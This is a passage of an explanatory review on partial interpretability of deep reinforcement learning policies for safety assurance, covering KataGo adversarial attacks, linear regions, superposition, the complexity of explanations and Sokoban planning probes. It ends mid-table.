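# Partial interpretability of learned policies for safety assurance in deep reinforcement learning

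## What does it mean to understand part of a learned policy?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, uses a neural network to choose actions and learns by trial and error. Such programs have beaten the best human players of Go. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) lists battery manufacturing and medical treatment plans among the other applications. Engineers write the training procedure, but the agent's behaviour emerges from training, and the finished network is a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what they do. Partial interpretability is the attempt to explain some of that network's parts or behaviours, and to test the explanation, while the rest stays unexplained.

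### The agent and its training

For example, an agent might steer a small delivery van through a city. At each moment, the *state* includes the van's position and speed, the parcels on board, and a cyclist twenty metres ahead. The agent observes part of this state through cameras and other sensors and picks an *action*, such as a steering angle and a braking force. It then receives a *reward*, a number the designers assign to what just happened, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel, −0.01 for every second on the road and −100 for a collision. An *episode* is one trip from the depot, ending at the customer's door or in a crash.

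The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes, and in deep reinforcement learning this rule is a neural network. Many agents also learn a *value function*, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect from a given situation onward. The estimate should be high when the agent is on a clear road two minutes from its destination, and should drop if it is behind a broken-down lorry.

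Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. They start out random, so the van drives badly on its first trips, which should be in a simulator. After a batch of episodes, a typical training algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward that the value function predicted. If braking early at a junction brought more reward than predicted, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make early braking more likely in similar situations, and if it brought less, the algorithm makes it less likely. The algorithm also adjusts the value function to bring its predictions closer to the rewards received. Even simple tasks take many repetitions. Soligo and colleagues, for example, trained agents on tiny grid worlds for six million frames.

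Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the aim of training in a form close to this:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ over $H$ steps. The reward is $r$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

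The formula evaluates behaviour only by reward, so any weights that produce behaviour that earns the reward satisfy it, including weights that make the van brake at junctions for a reason nobody intended.

### Inside the network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each *neuron* in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's *activation*. Soligo and colleagues used policy networks with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 32 neurons each. These networks are tiny, but up to 1,024 weights can connect the first hidden layer to the second.

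Agents that take in images or game boards often use convolutional layers. Such a layer applies the same small filter at every position of the grid, and the resulting grid of numbers is one *channel*. The van's network might contain a channel with high values wherever the camera image has a vertical edge, and a later one with high values wherever a pedestrian stands. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses Go networks with 256 channels, each a 19-by-19 grid, which makes 92,416 numbers per convolutional layer for a single board position. The channels are unlabeled, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each one responds to and whether the policy uses it.

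### Interpretability, explainability and partial accounts

Soligo and colleagues define *interpretability* as the extent to which people can examine and understand a model's inner workings, and *explainability* as an understanding of its behaviour from outside, usually constructed afterwards from inputs and outputs. A driving log showing that a van brakes for nearly every pedestrian provides evidence from outside the model. Tracing how information about a pedestrian's position passes through the network to the brake output would be interpretability.

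Vouros instead defines interpretability as a system's ability to supply the content of an explanation, and explainability as its ability to present that content to a user. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that even "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" are not used clearly and consistently. Soligo and colleagues' definitions suit safety work better because they separate evidence about the mechanism from evidence about the behaviour.

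Explanations also differ in how many inputs they cover. A *local explanation* accounts for one decision on one input, such as why the van braked at this crossing at 14:05. A *global explanation* holds for every input the network can receive. Much of what researchers find falls between the two and holds for a family of inputs whose boundaries are not always clear.

"Partial interpretability" is a working label, and the field has no agreed definition of it. A usable definition specifies what a claim explains, which inputs it covers, and how somebody tested it. Suppose an engineer finds three channels in a self-driving van's network that become active when a pedestrian stands near the kerb, and finds that setting them to zero stops the van from braking for pedestrians. The claim covers braking for pedestrians but not lane changes, and it holds on the footage the engineer tried, which may have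 shown only adults in daylight. The test was an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the network's activity or weights made to see how it affects behaviour. This is better evidence than noticing that the channels become active at the right moments, but Barez and colleagues point out that changing a behaviour by intervening is a much weaker result than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it. In this example, other channels might control braking for pedestrians at night.

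Researchers disagree about whether partial accounts are enough. According to Barez and colleagues, some want tools for monitoring and steering models now, without waiting for a complete understanding. Others argue for a complete causal account of the computation, even if it takes a great deal of resources.

### What a clean test record can establish

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the van, the use might be parcel delivery. The setting would be its *operating domain*, the conditions in which it is meant and permitted to work, such as certain streets in dry weather at speeds below 30 km/h.

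The obvious evidence to put forward is a long run of test drives without a failure. How much does such a run prove? Let $p$ be the unknown chance that an episode ends in failure. If the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

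The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Ten thousand clean episodes are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.03%. At that rate, a fleet making 20,000 trips a day could have six failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trips. If the engineers then retrain the network, they have a different policy, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

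The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test episodes come from the same conditions as the trips the van will make in service. Ten thousand trips in a dry July don't bound the failure rate on icy roads in January, or when someone works out what confuses the van and does it deliberately.

A test record also doesn't show why the agent passed. Two models with identical input–output behaviour can compute in very different ways, as Barez and colleagues note, one relying on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. For example, one van policy might stop at junctions because of the stop sign, and another because of the white line on the road, which in the test city always comes with a sign. Their logs match until a van reaches a junction where the paint has worn off. An engineer who could see which input drives the braking might tell the two policies apart in advance.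 This is the basic argument for examining a policy's internals, and most of the detailed evidence on whether doing so works comes from small agents in games and simulations.

### KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program that appeared in 2019, is a real example of a system with an excellent record and a gross fault. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its network has a policy head, which outputs a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure uses both to look ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

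*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time, at 4,096 visits per move, was much stronger than the best human players. People have not caught up since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first to beat KataGo in an official game, but with a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Shin went on to win the match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

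Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat one frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. After the team added a hard-coded rule against early passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary, which leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then encircles the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when it used 4,096 visits per move. The unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

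This adversary is so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it. Yet when it played KataGo, KataGo's value head typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, but their many ordinary games had not covered the situations that expose the fault, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before.

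After the attack had exposed the fault, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with the ring closed and one with it broken. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A version of KataGo that had trained against the attack differed from the original in much the same channels. This is a partial account in the sense above, and a thin one, because it gives only a location, and only for ring positions. A comparison cannot establish that those channels cause the misjudgement, and they offered the finding as a lead for further work.

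KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo's later networks and built their own defence, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on but failed against a newly trained one.

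| Network under attack | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, same network | new: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
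| May 2024, newer attacks added to training | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round defence | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences lowered attackers' win rates at high search from their 2022 level, and some attacks stopped working well once KataGo searched more. But the attackers needed little computing power. The one in the last row used less than 5% of what went into the network it beat.

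One suspected cause of the weakness was the convolutional design, since a small filter covers only a small patch of the board and a ring can span most of it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The ring attack also beat this program, although the team's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the program just below superhuman. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays its equal may never have reason to explore such positions.

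Ju and colleagues got a more hopeful result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Over 720 games that began from ring positions, the original adversary beat their purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. However, both networks had learned from human games, and the adversary was not retrained against the mixed network, which the table suggests makes the test easy. In 2026 KataGo also moved to a transformer design. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the analysis is significantly stronger, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. Those gains are in ordinary games, where KataGo was already superhuman when the ring attack beat it.

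## Why is it hard to explain a whole neural network?

Anyone can download every weight in KataGo's network, but nobody can explain how it judges a Go position. Four obstacles make it hard to turn millions of weights into an explanation that people can follow and test. A network switches between a very large number of linear rules. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Answering some questions about it may take an infeasible amount of computation. And a policy's actions help determine what it observes next, so explaining its decisions separately can miss their combined effect.

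### Linear rules that switch on and off

In many policy networks, the simple function at the end of each neuron is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. If a neuron's weighted sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and passes on the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and passes on zero, so it has no effect for that input. For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the network only multiplies and adds, so it reduces to one linear rule. In one pattern, a van's braking force might be 0.4 × speed − 0.2 × distance to the cyclist + 3. In another, it might depend on speed alone.

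The small policy networks of Soligo and colleagues have 64 hidden neurons. If these are all ReLU neurons, they allow at most $2^{64}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, about 18 billion billion, each with its own linear rule. A computer reading a million rules a second would need more than half a million years to read that many.

Far fewer patterns occur when the network has few inputs. Suppose the van's policy receives only two numbers, its speed and its distance to the cyclist, and has one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Each input is a point on a plane, with speed on one axis and distance on the other. Each neuron switches between off and on along a straight line, so the pattern stays the same within each region between the lines. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first at most once and adds at most two more, and in general the $k$-th line adds at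 most $k$. The 64 lines therefore make at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 64) = 2{,}081$ regions, so at most 2,081 patterns can occur.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the general count for $m$ neurons in one hidden layer and $n$ inputs, which holds for almost any choice of weights:

$$\text{regions}=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}\;\approx\;\frac{m^{n}}{n!}\quad\text{when } m \text{ is much larger than } n$$

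With 64 neurons, four inputs give 679,121 regions. With 64 inputs or more, the formula gives the full $2^{64}$.

A neuron in the second layer receives numbers that follow a different linear rule in each region, so the line along which it switches bends at every border. Bent lines can cut the sheet into many more pieces, and the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that networks with random weights have far fewer regions on average, with a limit much like the formula above, whatever the depth. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat slices through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. This was still roughly true when they trained networks to memorise random data, a task in which having many regions should help.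 Their explanation is that a neuron creates many regions only by switching on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which requires either very large or very finely coordinated weights, and ordinary training seldom finds these.

Reinforcement learning policies look similar, at least small ones. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained policies with 32 to 192 neurons to move simulated bodies, including a running robot called HalfCheetah. They followed the path of states through an episode and counted how often it crossed from one linear region into another. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons. Training increased the number of crossings along the finished policy's path by only about 50%, and the regions there were about as dense as along paths made by random actions.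 The researchers had expected training to pack small regions into the parts of the input space that the agent visits most, allowing finer control there.

For these robots, one episode passes through a limited number of linear rules and returns to some of them because running is cyclical. A complete account of a small policy with a handful of sensor readings is therefore much more feasible than $2^{64}$ suggests. The result doesn't carry over to a van with a camera. Even a 100-by-100 greyscale image has 10,000 inputs, which is more than the number of neurons in a small policy, so the formula rules out nothing. A complete list of rules also explains little by itself. A person reading 679,121 rules would still have to find out what they have in common, for example that the van brakes harder in nearly all of them as the cyclist gets closer.

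### Neurons that respond to several things

One way to look for such regularities is to label each neuron. Barez and colleagues describe the easy case, a neuron in a language model that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Changing its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Some early work assumed that many neurons were like this, but later studies found that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is *polysemantic* if changing its activation also affects the behaviour connected with each of those concepts.

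This makes a simple intervention easy to misread. Suppose one neuron in the van's network responds to both cyclists and wet cobblestones. An engineer who sets it to zero and sees the van fail to brake for a cyclist might label it the cyclist neuron. The label is correct but incomplete, and changing the neuron to improve braking for cyclists could also change how the van corners in the rain.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons. A small example shows how this can work. Take a layer of two neurons, whose activations may be negative to keep the arithmetic simple, and three things the van has to recognise:

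$$\text{cyclist}=(1,\,0)\qquad \text{roadworks}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\qquad \text{tram}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The next layer reads off each feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. If only a cyclist is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for "cyclist" is 1 and the other two readings are −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. The same happens with roadworks alone or a tram alone, so two neurons handle three features without error. The first neuron takes part in all three, so no single label fits it.

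This sharing causes errors when two features appear together. A cyclist riding past roadworks gives $\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$, and both features then read ½ instead of 1. A van that brakes only for readings above 0.7 would not brake. If cyclists and roadworks seldom coincide during training, the error reduces the reward only slightly, so training does little to correct it. An engineer who tested the features one at a time would find a perfect detector, and ordinary test drives would rarely include the combination that breaks it. Larger layers allow far more sharing, because a space with many dimensions holds many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

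Researchers have therefore moved from single neurons towards directions and other shapes in the space of activations. A popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be illusory or have no effect on behaviour, and that some of a network's concepts may have no natural description in human language. Most of this evidence comes from language models, but small game-playing agents also have unexplained parts. For example, the Sokoban agent in the next section still has unlabelled channels.

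### Sufficient reasons

Even if engineers managed to label every neuron, they might still be unable to answer simple questions about the network, because the answers could take too much computation. Proving anything about this difficulty requires an exact definition of an explanation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses the *sufficient reason*, a set of input variables whose values determine the output regardless of the values of the other variables.

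Let $f$ be a model with $n$ yes-or-no variables, let $x$ be an input, and let $S$ be a set of variables. $S$ is a local sufficient reason for the output $f(x)$ if

$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z$$

where the variables in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take their values from $z$. $S$ is a global sufficient reason if the same equation holds for every $x$ as well.

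For example, the van might brake according to the rule $f = x_1 \text{ OR } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$, where $x_1$ means that a cyclist is in the lane, $x_2$ that the traffic light is amber, and $x_3$ that there is room to stop before the junction. On the input (1, 0, 0), there is a cyclist, the light isn't amber, there is no room to stop, and the van brakes. As long as $x_1$ stays at 1, the van brakes under all four settings of the other two variables, so the cyclist alone, $\{x_1\}$, is a local sufficient reason for braking. Other inputs can have other sufficient reasons. On (1, 1, 1), $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are each enough.

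A global sufficient reason has to work for every input, so it must include every variable that ever makes a difference. Changing $x_1$ makes the van brake on (0, 0, 0), as does changing $x_2$ on (0, 0, 1) and changing $x_3$ on (0, 1, 0). The only global sufficient reason therefore contains all three variables.

Bassan and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Every function has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, meaning one from which nothing can be removed, and it consists of the variables that change the output on at least one input. But a single input can have many minimal local reasons, on the order of $2^n/\sqrt n$ in the worst case.

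### How hard the questions are

Complexity theory sorts problems by how computing time grows with their size. A *polynomial-time* algorithm takes a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size, such as $n^3$, and researchers treat problems with such an algorithm as tractable. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in *coNP* if every "no" answer does. Deciding whether "speed and distance" is a sufficient reason for the van's braking is a coNP problem, because one counterexample proves a "no" and anyone can check it by running the network once. A "yes" means that no counterexample exists among what may be $2^{100}$ settings of the other variables, and there may be no short way to prove that.

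The class *Sigma-2*, written $\Sigma_2^P$, adds a search to a coNP check. A typical question is whether some set of at most five variables settles the output for every setting of the rest. Checking even one proposed set is a coNP problem. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. If P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of a problem complete for NP, coNP or Sigma-2.

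These are some of Bassan and colleagues' results. Their decision-tree results cover a slightly broader family of models, and their neural-network results apply to fully connected ReLU networks.

| Question | Holds for | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of variables a sufficient reason? | one input | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is this set of variables a sufficient reason? | all inputs | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
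| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ variables? | one input | polynomial | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ variables? | all inputs | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does changing this variable alone change the output? | one input | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Does changing this variable alone change the output? | all inputs | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

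For linear models, local questions are easy and global ones are hard, as most people would expect. Suppose a linear model makes the van brake when $5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$ is at least 5. If all three variables are 1, the first contributes 5, which is enough whatever the values of the others, so the local reason is $\{x_1\}$. A global question is whether the second variable ever affects the decision. Despite its weight of 3, it never does, because it would matter only if the other two added up to at least 2 and less than 5, and their possible totals are 0, 1, 5 and 6. This example has four totals to check, but with 60 variables there would be $2^{59}$. Asking whether any of them falls in a narrow range is closely related to Subset Sum, a classic hard problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

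The order is reversed for neural networks and decision trees, where finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is harder than finding the smallest for all decisions. Bassan and colleagues found this surprising, and it means that global explanations are not always harder than local ones. There is only one minimal global reason, so an algorithm can find it by checking, one variable at a time, whether each ever changes the output. That takes $n$ hard checks, each done by a verification algorithm of the kind described in a later section. For a single decision there are many minimal reasons of different sizes, so the algorithm has to search among sets of variables as well as check them. For the last question in the table, the global version is harder even for neural networks, because the local version only requires running the network twice.

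For linear models and decision trees, the gap between local and global explanations follows from P ≠ NP. For neural networks, it requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP. Both assumptions are widely believed but unproven.

The global reason is also a weak explanation, although it takes comparatively little computation. It lists the variables that affect the action on at least one input, without describing what they do. In a policy that works from images, nearly every pixel probably changes the action on some input, so the global reason would include almost the whole image. The local reason would be more useful to an engineer investigating a crash.

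### Searching for circuits

Sufficient reasons concern the network's inputs. A *circuit* is instead a subset of its neurons and the connections between them, and it is *sufficient* for a behaviour if it still produces that behaviour with all the other neurons removed. An engineer might ask for a circuit of at most 20 neurons that still makes the van brake at this crossing. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studied many such questions for fully connected networks.

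Finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete for one input and Sigma-2-complete for all inputs, so the global question is harder for circuits. This is consistent with the results on sufficient reasons because the difficulty depends on what has to be checked, not only on whether the question is local or global. Checking a proposed circuit on one input means running it once, but checking a proposed sufficient reason for one input already requires considering every setting of the remaining variables.

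Adolfi and colleagues found that the circuit problem stays hard for shallow networks and under five standard kinds of approximation, such as finding a circuit that has at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one. Several related problems are also hard, including finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

Some useful questions are easy to answer, such as how to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is a sufficient circuit together with one neuron that it can't do without. A simple way to find one for a single input is to delete neurons one at a time in any order. The complete network gives the right output, so if the empty one doesn't, some deletion must be the first to break the behaviour. The neurons left just before that deletion form the circuit, and the deleted neuron is the essential one. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may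 still contain many neurons that don't contribute to the behaviour.

A popular automated method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. They think this helps explain why circuits that pass tests on a dataset can fail on other inputs, and why results vary so much between tasks.

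Another manageable question is whether the behaviour on a given input stays the same whichever neurons are removed from a small group the engineer has already chosen. For ten neurons there are 1,024 combinations, and a computer can try them all. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron added to the group, but it does not depend on the size of the network. This is encouraging for partial interpretability, which often aims to test a claim about a few named parts.

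### What hardness proofs leave open

A hardness proof typically shows how to build networks that encode a known hard problem, and concludes that no fast method works on every network. A particular network, such as a trained van policy, may still have a structure that makes the questions easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The proofs also describe how the work grows with network size, so little follows from them about a policy with 64 neurons. Good software can often solve NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the single-input circuit problem into a logic problem for which mature solvers exist. Much of the difficulty also comes from asking for the smallest explanation, and a safety engineer may be content with a circuit of 30 neurons even if 20 would be enough.

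How hard a linear model is to explain can depend greatly on the particular model. Subset Sum is easy when the numbers are small whole numbers, because a computer can keep a list of the totals it can reach. The linear models that are hard to explain have many variables and finely graded weights.

Some statements about hardness also became weaker in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one of the algorithms that beat this bound. These algorithms are still much slower than polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains open and the results that assume it are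 unaffected, including those for linear models and decision trees.

Claims that a problem needs exponential time lose their support if they relied on the hypothesis, but they may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum, whose best known algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. The finding that shallow networks don't make circuit search easy rests on a separate assumption. Nobody has refuted that assumption, but the hypothesis would have implied it, so there is now one less reason to believe it.

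Finding the smallest local reason in a neural network is Sigma-2-complete, so under the usual assumptions no polynomial number of calls to a verification tool is always enough. Bassan and colleagues write that it takes exponentially many calls, which is a stronger claim than completeness supports.

None of this helps anyone explain a network today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's paper is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input.

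### When decisions add up to a trajectory

The obstacles so far apply to any neural network, including one that only sorts photographs. A policy presents another because it acts in a *closed loop*, where each action changes the situation the policy observes next.

This can defeat an explanation even when the policy is trivial. Suppose the van's steering follows a single linear rule, with no ReLU patterns, no superposition and nothing hard to compute. At each step it measures its offset $x$ from the centre of the lane and steers back by $1.5x$. How far the van actually moves sideways also depends on its speed, through a factor $g$:

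$$x_{t+1}=x_t-1.5\,g\,x_t=(1-1.5\,g)\,x_t$$

At low speed, with $g = 1$, the offset is multiplied by −0.5 at each step. A van that starts 10 cm to the left moves to 5 cm on the right, then 2.5 cm on the left, and soon drives straight. At a higher speed, with $g = 1.4$, the multiplier is −1.1. The van goes from 10 cm on the left to 11 cm on the right, then 12.1 cm on the left. After 20 steps it is 67 cm off centre and still swinging wider.

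In both runs, the correct explanation for every decision is that the van was off to one side and steered towards the other. This explanation is global, since it holds for every offset. But it doesn't show that the second van is about to leave its lane, because that depends on how the van responds to steering as well as on the policy. Explaining the trajectory, or proving that it stays safe, also requires a description of the van and the road.

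Scale also makes real policies hard to explain. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of 50 steps has about $10^{30}$ possible action sequences, and each may lead it through different situations. Barez and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in language models. Most methods for finding circuits explain how the model produced a single token (a word or part of a word), and researchers still struggle to summarise the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens.

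The loop also affects measurements. When Cohan and colleagues measured linear regions along the finished policy's path, the regions became denser during training. When they measured along the path the policy took at each stage of training, the regions became sparser, mainly because the paths grew longer as the robot learned to move. The trend for the same network therefore depended on which inputs they looked at. They also trained networks to copy the actions of finished HalfCheetah policies, and these networks didn't show the same rise in density. One possible reason, they suggest, is that a reinforcement learning agent first learns from the situations its own poor early actions lead to, and this shapes how the network later divides up its inputs.

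Interventions need particular care for the same reason. Suppose an engineer switches off the van's pedestrian channels at the start of a trip and the van later hits a bollard. The channels may help it detect bollards, or the van may have failed to slow down at a crossing, reached the next corner too fast and slid. To separate these explanations, the engineer can replay one recorded trip to both versions of the network and compare their actions moment by moment. This shows the channels' direct effect on each decision, which is the evidence needed for a claim such as "these channels control braking for pedestrians". To claim that the van is safe without the channels, the engineer must let both versions drive and compare whole trips.

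## How much of a planning agent's network has been explained?

One of the most detailed accounts of a policy that acts over many steps is of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have labelled about three quarters of the channels in its memory, and they can follow a plan from its first few squares to the move the agent makes. They still can't explain some of its choices, and the accounts of larger agents are much less detailed.

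### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, for example by leaving a box in a corner. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid whose outer squares are all wall. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right. It loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

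The network, DRC(3,3), comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and a ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. The network has three of these layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. A layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board, so the whole memory has 96 channels, or 9,600 numbers on a 10-by-10 board. At every tick, each layer updates its channels using the current picture of the board, the output of the previous layer and its own earlier values. A final block turns the third layer's channels into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

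The agent learned by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning that it had no built-in model of the game's rules or procedure for searching through possible moves. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels, while a large convolutional network without memory solved 96%. Guez and colleagues argued that the agent had learned to plan because it coped with new levels, learned from relatively little data, and solved more levels if it had extra time before its first move. But a large collection of rules of thumb might also produce this behaviour, so testing their claim required evidence from inside the network.

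### Reading plans with probes

The first such evidence came from *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one probe to predict whether the agent will push a box off a given square and, if so, in which direction it will next do so. Another predicted the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had just 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a solution itself. Probes that received the raw board instead did far worse.

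The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate from tick to tick, as expected if the network was still computing its plan.

The researchers then changed the agent's plan by editing its activations. They drew 25 levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and rotated and mirrored them to get 200. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, the researchers changed the activations so that the squares on the short route encoded "never", and until the first push they also marked the start of the long route. With changes to the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 80.6% of the time, compared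 with 4.1% for random changes of the same size. The gap was much smaller in the first layer, where the targeted changes succeeded 56.2% of the time and random ones 31.5%.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on their own DRC(3,3), which had 1.29 million weights, using difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the plan was harder, and when they used the probe to impose a particular direction on a box, the agent followed it 49.3% of the time. The agent often ignored directions that would have jammed the box, so they also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without jamming it. This best-case score was 82.5%. For the probe that predicted the agent's own path, the two scores were 7.1% and 20.7%.

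### Path channels

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) showed that the same network's plan can be read without a probe. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many correspond to one direction of movement. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there. The channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the researchers had to correct for this shift before the pattern lined up.

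They tested the labels by editing channels to change the agent's next action. The last column shows how often this worked for each group with a reported score.

| Group | Channels | What a high value marks | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
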